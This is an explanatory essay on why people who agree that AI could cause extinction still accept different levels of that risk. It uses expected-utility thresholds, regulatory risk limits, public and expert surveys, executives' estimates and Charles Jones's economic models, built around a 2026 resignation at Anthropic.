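# Why AI developers and governments who agree on the danger accept different risks

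## How can people agree on a danger and disagree about running it?

Companies in several countries are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work. Many of the researchers building them think the attempt could end in human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Much of the public argument is about how likely that is, but people also argue about what to do at a given probability. Two people with the same information and the same estimate can disagree about whether to go ahead because they value the possible outcomes differently.

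A public example came in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when one employee resigned with a warning about the danger of AI and a colleague who agreed with him stayed. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), resigned on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced his announcement, in which he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger leads a team that looks for ways Anthropic's alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems do what their makers intend, could fail. Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), that Coxon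 was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the risk from present models was low, and was worried about AI that builds its own successors.

Hubinger's figure is not eccentric in his field. Smith cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave 5% to 10% to extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording, and the average was between 15% and 20%. (An average that far above the median means that a minority gave very high numbers.)

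It is harder to say how closely the two men agree. Coxon gave no number, and "by the end of the decade" is a much shorter period than Hubinger's ten years. They may also differ on a factual question, whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the exchange as two verdicts on the same argument, that nobody can stop alone because stopping hands the lead to whoever worries least. On this reading, Hubinger thought the argument was a good enough reason to keep working there and Coxon did not. But in All Things Considered's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), a radio interview, Coxon said that colleagues who share his fears stay because they think the race is inevitable and want to make it safer, and that they may be right. At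 a later event at Stanford, reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said he was not sure that leaving had been the right decision and might even go back. He could share all of Hubinger's values and differ only in his guess about where he would be useful, so the exchange does not settle why people who agree on a danger disagree about running it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who announced a move to Anthropic in late 2025, set out the same combination of views at greater length in *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify any developer taking that risk. He took the job anyway because he thought he might help the transition go well from there. A worried person can think a company should not build superintelligence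 and still decide, without contradiction, to work there. The rest of this section concerns whether a company should build it.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone expects an event. A utility is a number that measures how good someone thinks an outcome would be. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person should pick the option with the highest expected utility.

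Suppose two people agree that a coin is fair, and each can take $45 for certain or toss the coin for $100 or nothing. The first values every dollar equally, so the toss is worth $50 to her and she chooses it over the $45. The second has a $45 bill due tonight. On a scale where $0 is 0 and $100 is 100, he values the $45 at 70 and the toss at 50, so he takes the $45.

The scale sets the worst outcome, catastrophe, at 0 and the best, safe success, at 100. These endpoints are a convention and make no claim about the world. The actor's preferences determine where holding back from AI falls between them. A value of 80 means only that the actor is indifferent between holding back for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of safe success and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

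### What Aumann's theorem covers

A well-known theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out lasting disagreement among reasonable people. It concerns two people with the same priors, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Each then learns something, possibly different from what the other learns, and arrives at a new probability, called a posterior, for some event. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

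A small example shows why the condition has to be so strong. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Ann knows it is 1 or 2, so she says one half. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third. Each can work out the other's figure in advance, yet they still differ. If they keep talking, however, they come to agree. Once Ben has said one third, everyone knows the card is not the 4. If Ann held the upper pair, she would now be sure the card was the 3 and would say zero. She says one half again, so Ben concludes that she holds the lower pair and moves to one half as well.

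If two AI researchers had started from the same priors and pooled what they know, a persisting gap between their probabilities of extinction would need explaining. Real people may well start from different priors, and reading each other's posts falls short of common knowledge. More importantly here, the theorem is about the probability of an event and doesn't involve utilities. Ann and Ben converge because each one's figure carries information about the card, but there is no equivalent hidden fact about how much a cure for cancer is worth to somebody. People do change their values in conversation, but no theorem of this kind implies that they must end up with the same ones.

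### The threshold

The decision to build can be reduced to three outcomes. Let catastrophe be worth 0, holding back be worth R, and safe success be worth S, with S larger than R and R larger than 0. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the actor goes ahead. Going ahead then has an expected utility of

p × 0 + (1 − p) × S = (1 − p)S.

Holding back is worth R. The actor prefers going ahead when (1 − p)S is greater than R. Dividing both sides by S and rearranging gives

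p < 1 − R/S.

The right-hand side is the actor's acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers going ahead. The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to S.

Suppose three actors all believe that p is 10% and value safe success at 100. Going ahead is then worth 90 to each of them. They differ only in how much they value holding back.

| Actor | Worth of holding back (R) | Worth of going ahead at p = 10% | Threshold | Choice |
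|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 90 | 2% | Holds back |
| B | 80 | 90 | 20% | Goes ahead |
| C | 50 | 90 | 50% | Goes ahead |

Actors A, B and C can disagree about running a danger without any of them being mistaken about how large it is. A might think that life without superintelligence is already nearly as good as life gets. B might be ill and hoping for a treatment that only faster research would bring in time. C might expect a hated rival to win if C stands aside.

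The table also shows how much better evidence could change these decisions. If new experiments raised the shared estimate from 10% to 15%, nobody would change their decision. At 25%, B would stop but C would continue. A would go ahead only if the estimate fell below 2%. A campaign could convince everyone that the risk is "real" without changing any of the three decisions.

The formula's threshold restates the actor's attitude to risk and does not explain it, because utility is defined by the risks an actor would accept. Setting R at 80 already means that the actor would run a 20% risk of catastrophe to get safe success. An explanation has to identify what raises or lowers R, S or the zero point.

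Economists look first at how quickly extra gains lose value, which they call the curvature of utility and use to explain risk aversion. This curvature changes the distance between R and S. If a world ten times richer would feel only slightly better than the present one, R is close to S and the threshold is near zero. If each further gain counts almost as much as the last, S is further from R and the threshold is higher.

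Delay can lower R, because later success may be worth less to an actor. Suppose that waiting removes the danger and leads to the same success later. If the actor loses a fifth of the value by waiting, because it is impatient or may not live to see the result, then R is 80 and the threshold is 20%. In this simple case, the threshold equals the share of value lost. Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years, since the time would go into learning how to build it safely. This implies that R is high for nearly everyone, which an old or sick person could reasonably dispute.

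The chance that a rival will win if an actor holds back also lowers R. Status can raise S for an actor who enjoys being first and lower R for one who would hate to come second.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a world without humans is worth, which the calculation so far has set at 0. Some people think AI successors could make such a world valuable. If catastrophe is worth C instead of 0, the same algebra gives a threshold of (S − R)/(S − C). For actor B, raising C from 0 to 40 raises the threshold from 20% to 33%. Someone who fears a future worse than extinction would set C below 0, and at −100 B's threshold drops to 10%.

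R depends on beliefs as well as values, because what an actor has after holding back depends on what everyone else does, and people who agree on p may disagree about that. Carlsmith writes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes Anthropic's argument that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of his former colleagues set R too low because of a factual error, which Aumann-style conversation could in principle correct. Before blaming a disagreement on values, one has to check that the parties agree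 on what would follow from stopping as well as on what might follow from continuing.

### Accepting a risk and denying it

An actor can go ahead because it tolerates a high risk or because it estimates the risk to be low, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone. A developer who believes the risk is 1% and would tolerate 2% builds the same system as one who believes it is 10% and would tolerate 20%. Being convinced that the risk is 10% would stop the first developer but not the second, who already believes it.

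Two days after Coxon's resignation, President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not "win AI" (Mason 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). The first remark is most naturally read as denying the danger, since few people would say they don't mind extinction. The second is about R, because it implies that losing the race would be very bad. But if he puts p near zero, he doesn't need that reason to go ahead, since at p = 0 anyone who prefers safe success to holding back would do so. The heads of two large AI businesses also differ over the danger itself. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, while Jensen Huang, who runs the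 chipmaker Nvidia, questions Coxon's claims about the future. Amodei soon afterwards called for a coordinated slowdown, which makes more sense if he accepts the risk under pressure than if he denies it.

Coxon wrote in his announcement that many people at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understand them and race regardless. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, drew a similar distinction when he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin that July. He said that many players in AI do not believe in the risks and that some may not care about them. He imagined a person content with a 10% chance of destroying the world and a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history, but said he does not feel that way himself.

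The formula shows how unusual that person would have to be. Suppose that in the remaining 80% of cases he ends up at R, the same as if he had held back. If extinction is valued at zero, the gamble is worth 0.1S + 0.8R, which exceeds R only if S is more than twice R. He must therefore value winning more than twice as much as everything he would otherwise have. Such people may exist, but Karnofsky doesn't estimate how many, and someone who privately thinks the danger is 0.1% could easily be mistaken for one.

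It also matters whose lives are at risk. A mountaineer who accepts a 10% chance of dying applies her threshold to her own life, while a developer who accepts a 10% chance of extinction applies his to everyone's. The formula 1 − R/S doesn't capture this difference, because it describes what one actor prefers, not what that actor may do to others. This was part of Coxon's complaint when he wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Carlsmith holds that no private company should be in a position to impose a risk like this on every living person, and that ideally no single government would be either. Someone can believe this and still think the gamble is a good one, just as a surgeon can be sure that an operation is worth the risk and still need the patient's consent.

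The gains are also less widely shared than the danger. Employees who hold stock in an AI company personally receive part of S, and lose money if the company drops out. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict of interest when readers pressed him, but planned to accept the stock anyway for the time being. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of his shares there. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Most people exposed to the danger hold no shares and have no vote on the matter. They are in the position of actor A, who would accept a risk of at most 2% but faces 10% as soon as B or C goes ahead.

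## How much risk do people say they would accept?

Actor A's 2% was an invented figure, and nobody has established what risk most people would accept. For older dangers, though, some safety regulators publish the highest risk of death they will allow.

### Limits in regulated industries

Britain's figures go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. In its response, HSE quoted his reasoning that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation.

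HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later applied the approach to all hazards, dividing risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the bottom region, it is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator usually asks for little more. In the tolerable region between them, people may run a risk for its benefits if it has been properly assessed and is as low as reasonably practicable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the equivalent figure from American aviation.

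| Setting | What the limit covers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British industry, including nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

The limit for workers is ten times higher, presumably because they are paid to take the risk and have some choice about it. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran. Nobody polled workers to set the limit. Most jobs are much safer than the limit requires. In British construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438.

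Under the previous section's threshold, 1 − R/S, a large enough prize (S) can justify almost any risk. HSE's upper limit does not depend on S, because it rests on the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, however much others might gain.

These are also limits on one person's chance of dying, so they fit extinction poorly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk from societal risk, the probability of a single event with many deaths. If each of 8 billion people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, the expected number of deaths is 800,000. That is true whether the deaths would be scattered or there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everybody dies at once, but only the second case could leave no survivors. HSE allows for this difference by holding that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small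 the likelihood". It also says that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war, and an AI developer who thinks a dangerous rival is about to win could claim a similar exception.

### Stuart Russell's proposal for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has put a number on the acceptable risk of human extinction from AI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports his deposition of 2 December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Russell said that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. In a press article from the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he compared AI with nuclear power. If the acceptable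 chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, which makes AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

People in the field give estimates such as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which comes to about 1% a year if spread evenly. This is a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one. It is also about a hundred times HSE's ordinary limit for the public, so a person could reject Russell's limits as absurdly strict and still find that a 10% risk exceeds the limit for a chemical works.

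Russell infers what humanity would accept from an analogy with nuclear plants, and this is the weak point in his argument. Extinction is far more than ten or a hundred times worse than a meltdown, so a limit based on lives lost would be much stricter than his. A limit that took benefits into account might be looser than his, because there are other ways to make electricity, whereas some people hope AI will cure diseases that nothing else will cure in their lifetimes.

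When lawyers asked Russell whether any scientifically reliable method exists for putting a percentage on the risk of extinction, he said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. HSE treats a risk as tolerable only if it has been properly assessed, so a risk that nobody can measure doesn't qualify, whatever the limit. Russell told NDTV in February 2026 that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. This broader request doesn't depend on 1 in 100 million being the right number.

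### What surveys ask

No published survey appears to ask the public or experts for the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits, so there is no median or spread to report. The large surveys ask how likely such an outcome is, or how fast development should go. Economists have used models to calculate how much risk people ought to accept, but these results don't show how much people say they would accept. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth.

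In the survey cited in the previous section, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A researcher who gave the median answer of 5% might think that risk is far too high to proceed or well worth taking, and their answer doesn't show which.

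Surveys of the public come a little closer to measuring how much risk people would accept. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used one slider to rate the likelihood of extinction within a decade or two and another to rate its impact. They then chose between accelerating AI progress, keeping the current rate, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. Someone who puts the likelihood at 20% and chooses to keep the current rate may be willing to tolerate that risk, or may only doubt that a pause would work.

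A US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, comes closest to a question about acceptable risk. A majority thought that expert-level AI should never be developed, or only once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Just under one in ten supported developing it without that condition. But the survey put no number on "safe", so one respondent may have meant a risk of 1 in a million and another a risk of 1 in 50.

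The pollster Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's resignation. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and did not ask for a pause. These people might be accepting the risk, but they could also all be among the 22% who did not know what should happen.

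On the right, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, compared with 58% and 28% on the left. The two sides may differ in how much risk they will accept. But part of the gap may come from different beliefs about the danger, because 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right.

### What executives have said

Several heads of AI companies have estimated the danger of AI and kept building it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Musk's estimate as up to 20% and says Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a range of about 10% to 25% for Altman, Amodei and Musk together, and notes that they continued development unabated.

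These numbers are forecasts for the world, and by themselves they don't show how much risk a person would accept. If a man says 20% and carries on, it follows that he accepts at least a 20% risk only if stopping would bring the risk down to zero. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% with his company in the race and 21% without it, because his company is more careful than its rivals. He could stay in even if he would refuse a 1% gamble with humanity, because he thinks leaving would raise the risk.

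Executives often give reasons of this form. One example is Anthropic's argument about the least cautious developers catching up. Another comes from Russell's testimony that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told him they were in a race they could not pull out of. Russell also told NDTV that one chief executive, whom he did not name, thought the scenarios so grim that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate. If Russell reported this accurately, that executive was not content with the risk. However, both remarks reach the public through Russell, who has campaigned for regulation and has an interest in showing that the industry privately agrees with him.

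Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike Russell, neither signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Blaze reports that by September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all agreed it was time to pace AI development. Neither the 2023 statement nor this later position commits its supporters to a particular level of risk.

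Musk gave a more personal reason in July 2025, and an unusual one because it does not depend on a rival. At the launch of Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, and would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Taken literally, this means he places some value on the bad outcome because he would get to watch it, so C, as defined in the previous section, is above zero for him, which raises his threshold. He could equally have been expressing resignation or joking.

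Other executives warn without giving a figure. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity might lose control of a self-improving AI and that the industry should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop.

### What company policies treat as acceptable

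The large developers' published safety policies would be the natural place to state a highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, but none appears to do so. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A typical one is the point at which a model could guide a non-expert through making and using a biological or chemical weapon. Such a threshold determines when the developer must act, but not how much risk may remain after the safeguards are in place, which is what a regulator of nuclear plants would limit.

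*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether they define a risk tolerance. One developer scored 8% on this criterion. Its policy stated no tolerance, so the graders could only infer one from its capability thresholds and the phrase "severe public safety risks". They recommended that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, preferably as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths.

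Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If every company refused to release a model that added more than half a percentage point to the existing risk, ten releases could still raise the total by five points without anyone breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can accumulate this way, and contrast this approach with that of mature industries, which test systems against fixed criteria. They add that some developers weigh benefits against risks when deciding whether to release a model. HSE permits that too, but only for risks below its upper limit.

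A company would have good reasons to avoid writing down a number. If it promised to keep the risk below 1%, it would have to show that it had, and nobody knows how to do that. The promise would also invite the public to ask who had agreed to the 1%.

### Why the answers are weak evidence

People can state a probability or tick a box marked "pause" without consequence, and their answers can change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard that lasted about an hour. The median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was the speaker and argued that the danger is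 great, so their estimates are a poor guide to what other people believe. But most people have never thought about what chance of extinction they would accept, and an answer made up on the spot would probably be at least as easy to change as these estimates were.

Executives' numbers aren't more reliable than survey respondents' just because executives have more at stake. Hubinger gave his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios reported that many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Axios also notes that people inside a lab can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. By contrast, an aviation engineer who says 1 in a billion means a failure rate.

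The questions are also worded differently. Things going "really, really badly" need not mean extinction, and some questions specify a decade while others set no date. Even when the wordings were similar, the share of AI researchers who gave a chance of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across four versions of the question. Politico's poll found 48% in favor of a pause, while in the same month CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

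Interviewers ask executives how likely disaster is but seldom ask what likelihood would make them stop. Executives' answers to the second question would depend on both their attitude to risk and their guesses about what rivals would do. To learn Musk's threshold, an interviewer would have to ask him at what probability of disaster he would stop if everyone else had agreed to stop too.

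## How much risk would greater wealth justify?

Economists can estimate, without interviewing anyone, how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for greater wealth. They start from the value people put on their lives and add an assumption about how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to them. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, made a calculation of this kind that several later writers have extended. A peer-reviewed version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), followed in American Economic Review: Insights. Jones wanted to find out which assumptions determine whether AI should be shut down, and did not claim to settle that question.

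### A planner with a switch

In Jones's first model, a planner who cares equally about everyone decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises average consumption per person by 10%, whereas American growth has averaged about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Each year also carries a fixed chance that everyone dies. Jones tries 1% and 2%, and says he made up both figures. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger come at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption stays at the new level forever.

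The planner needs a way to compare lost lives with extra consumption. Jones takes the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to be worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more dollar. Being dead has a utility of zero.

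Suppose the yearly risk is 1%. Running the AI for one year brings a gain of 10% of consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain and the loss both apply to every later year, so the length of the future cancels out. The planner switches the AI on because the gain is larger than the expected loss.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. Once v reaches 10, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 10 = 10%, which equals the growth it brings, so the planner switches the AI off. In general, the planner stops when v equals g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

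If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the planner never starts. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

### The one-in-three gamble

How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, so a person's reluctance to gamble a given share of their consumption is the same whether they are rich or poor. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures that reluctance. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

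With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c. For v to reach 10, log c must reach 4, so consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years with a 1% risk of extinction each year is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

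The gamble looks less attractive in units of utility. Life today is worth 6 and life after the boom is worth 10, so the gamble's expected utility is 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, only about 12% more than today's. If the planner had a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of a 55-fold rise, it would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%. It stops at 33% because it weighs each additional year separately, and the gain from the forty-first year doesn't justify that year's risk.

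The result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner uses AI for 40 years, but at 2% the planner doesn't use it at all. Jones remarks that both figures are surely within the range of uncertainty about the danger.

### Why infinite wealth can be worth so little

When γ is 2, the same calibration gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Doubling today's consumption adds half a unit of utility, the next doubling adds a quarter, and the third adds an eighth. Utility cannot exceed 7, and the average American is already at 6. The value of a year of life now rises much faster, reaching 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance. Jones (2025) explained in slides from November of that year that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen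 TV, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

In a second model, the planner has no yearly switch and must either deploy the AI for good, at a one-off risk of extinction, or never deploy it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones then calculates the highest risk the planner would accept for different benefits. One is a singularity, which here means consumption becomes infinite immediately.

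| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises the threshold only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. If the alternative were to stay at today's standard of living forever, the threshold would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people much of the way to the ceiling without AI, which halves the threshold to about 7%.

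If γ is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* also favors values above 1, because most estimates of individual risk aversion lie there. However, it warns that these models use γ to represent both attitudes to risk and preferences about spreading spending over time. Economists often estimate γ from how people spread their spending, and nobody knows whether those estimates also show how much risk humanity should take with its survival.

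The ceiling may rise over time because new products give people more to buy. Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, attributes this point to the economist Philip Trammell. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago, for example, could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 9, the threshold in the simple comparison would rise from 14% to 33% (1 − 6/9). A planner with γ = 2 would then accept about as much risk as Jones's log planner.

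### Why longer lives make the planner bolder

Jones also asks what happens if the AI cures enough disease to cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live to 200 on average. The threshold for 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3.

Houlden shows where a figure of about 25% comes from. Suppose people discount their own future by 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of death. A life at constant utility is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years. Halving the chance of death to 0.5% raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. The threshold formula then gives 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. Consumption doesn't appear in this calculation, so the result doesn't depend on γ.

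The value of extra consumption is capped, but an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". For an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad, so only the total risk matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also bases an argument about the timing of AI on life expectancy.

The size of this effect depends on the generous assumption that AI would halve mortality at every age, which is far more than curing one disease would do. It also depends on the cures never arriving without the dangerous AI. If slower research or a narrower medical AI would deliver them thirty years later, the planner gains only thirty years of lower mortality by accepting the risk.

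### One estimate and opposite policies

Suppose two planners agree that deploying the AI carries a one-off 10% chance of extinction and would bring 10% growth but no medical gains. The first has nearly log utility and accepts a risk of up to 35%, so it deploys. The second has a γ of 2 and accepts a risk of up to 4.9%, so it refuses.

The two planners could still come to agree without changing that estimate. If the second planner became convinced that the AI would halve mortality, its threshold would rise to 29% and it would deploy too. People who seem to differ in their willingness to take risks may therefore disagree about how much AI would improve medicine.

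People with the same γ can also choose differently if one is richer than the other. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and would start the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times their yearly consumption, and would refuse a yearly risk of 1%. Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing to gamble on AI for this reason, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

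He also suggests there that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. His own model makes this puzzling, because they are very rich. Even with log utility, someone who consumes a thousand times the average values a year of life at about 13 times their yearly consumption, and should turn down 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%. So a billionaire who accepts such a risk is probably not doing it to raise his own consumption, unless his γ is below 1. He may expect to live longer, care about other people's incomes, think the risk is smaller, or want something the model leaves out.

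### Aaronson's Faust parameter

People may accept risk for knowledge as well as for money and health. In February 2023, before Jones's paper, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, described this tradeoff in *Should GPT exist?* He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%.

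The Faust parameter is the risk a person would accept in exchange for knowledge. The γ in Jones's model applies to consumption and doesn't measure how much someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A person could therefore be very cautious in Jones's model and still have a high Faust parameter, or the reverse.

Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them in his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and then gave a probability of around 2%, the same as his threshold, that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. If knowledge were the only benefit, a risk equal to his threshold would leave him undecided. But he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without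 AI. Holding back is less attractive to someone who thinks the world is already in danger, and Aaronson favored proceeding with "extreme caution".

### Waiting until the risk falls

Jones's planner can deploy the AI or refuse it, but cannot wait for safety research to make the AI less dangerous. Jones acknowledges this omission and says his calculations apply once the risk has fallen as far as it can.

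With log utility and the other settings of Jones's second model, the future is worth about 350 units without AI and 550 with it, provided humanity survives. A planner who had to choose between deploying now and never deploying would accept a 10% risk, since 90% of 550 is 495, and would even accept 35%. But a year's delay lowers the expected value by only about 3 units, while each percentage point taken off the risk adds 5.5. The planner should therefore wait as long as each year of delay lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point, as it would if the risk could soon be cut from 10% to 5%.

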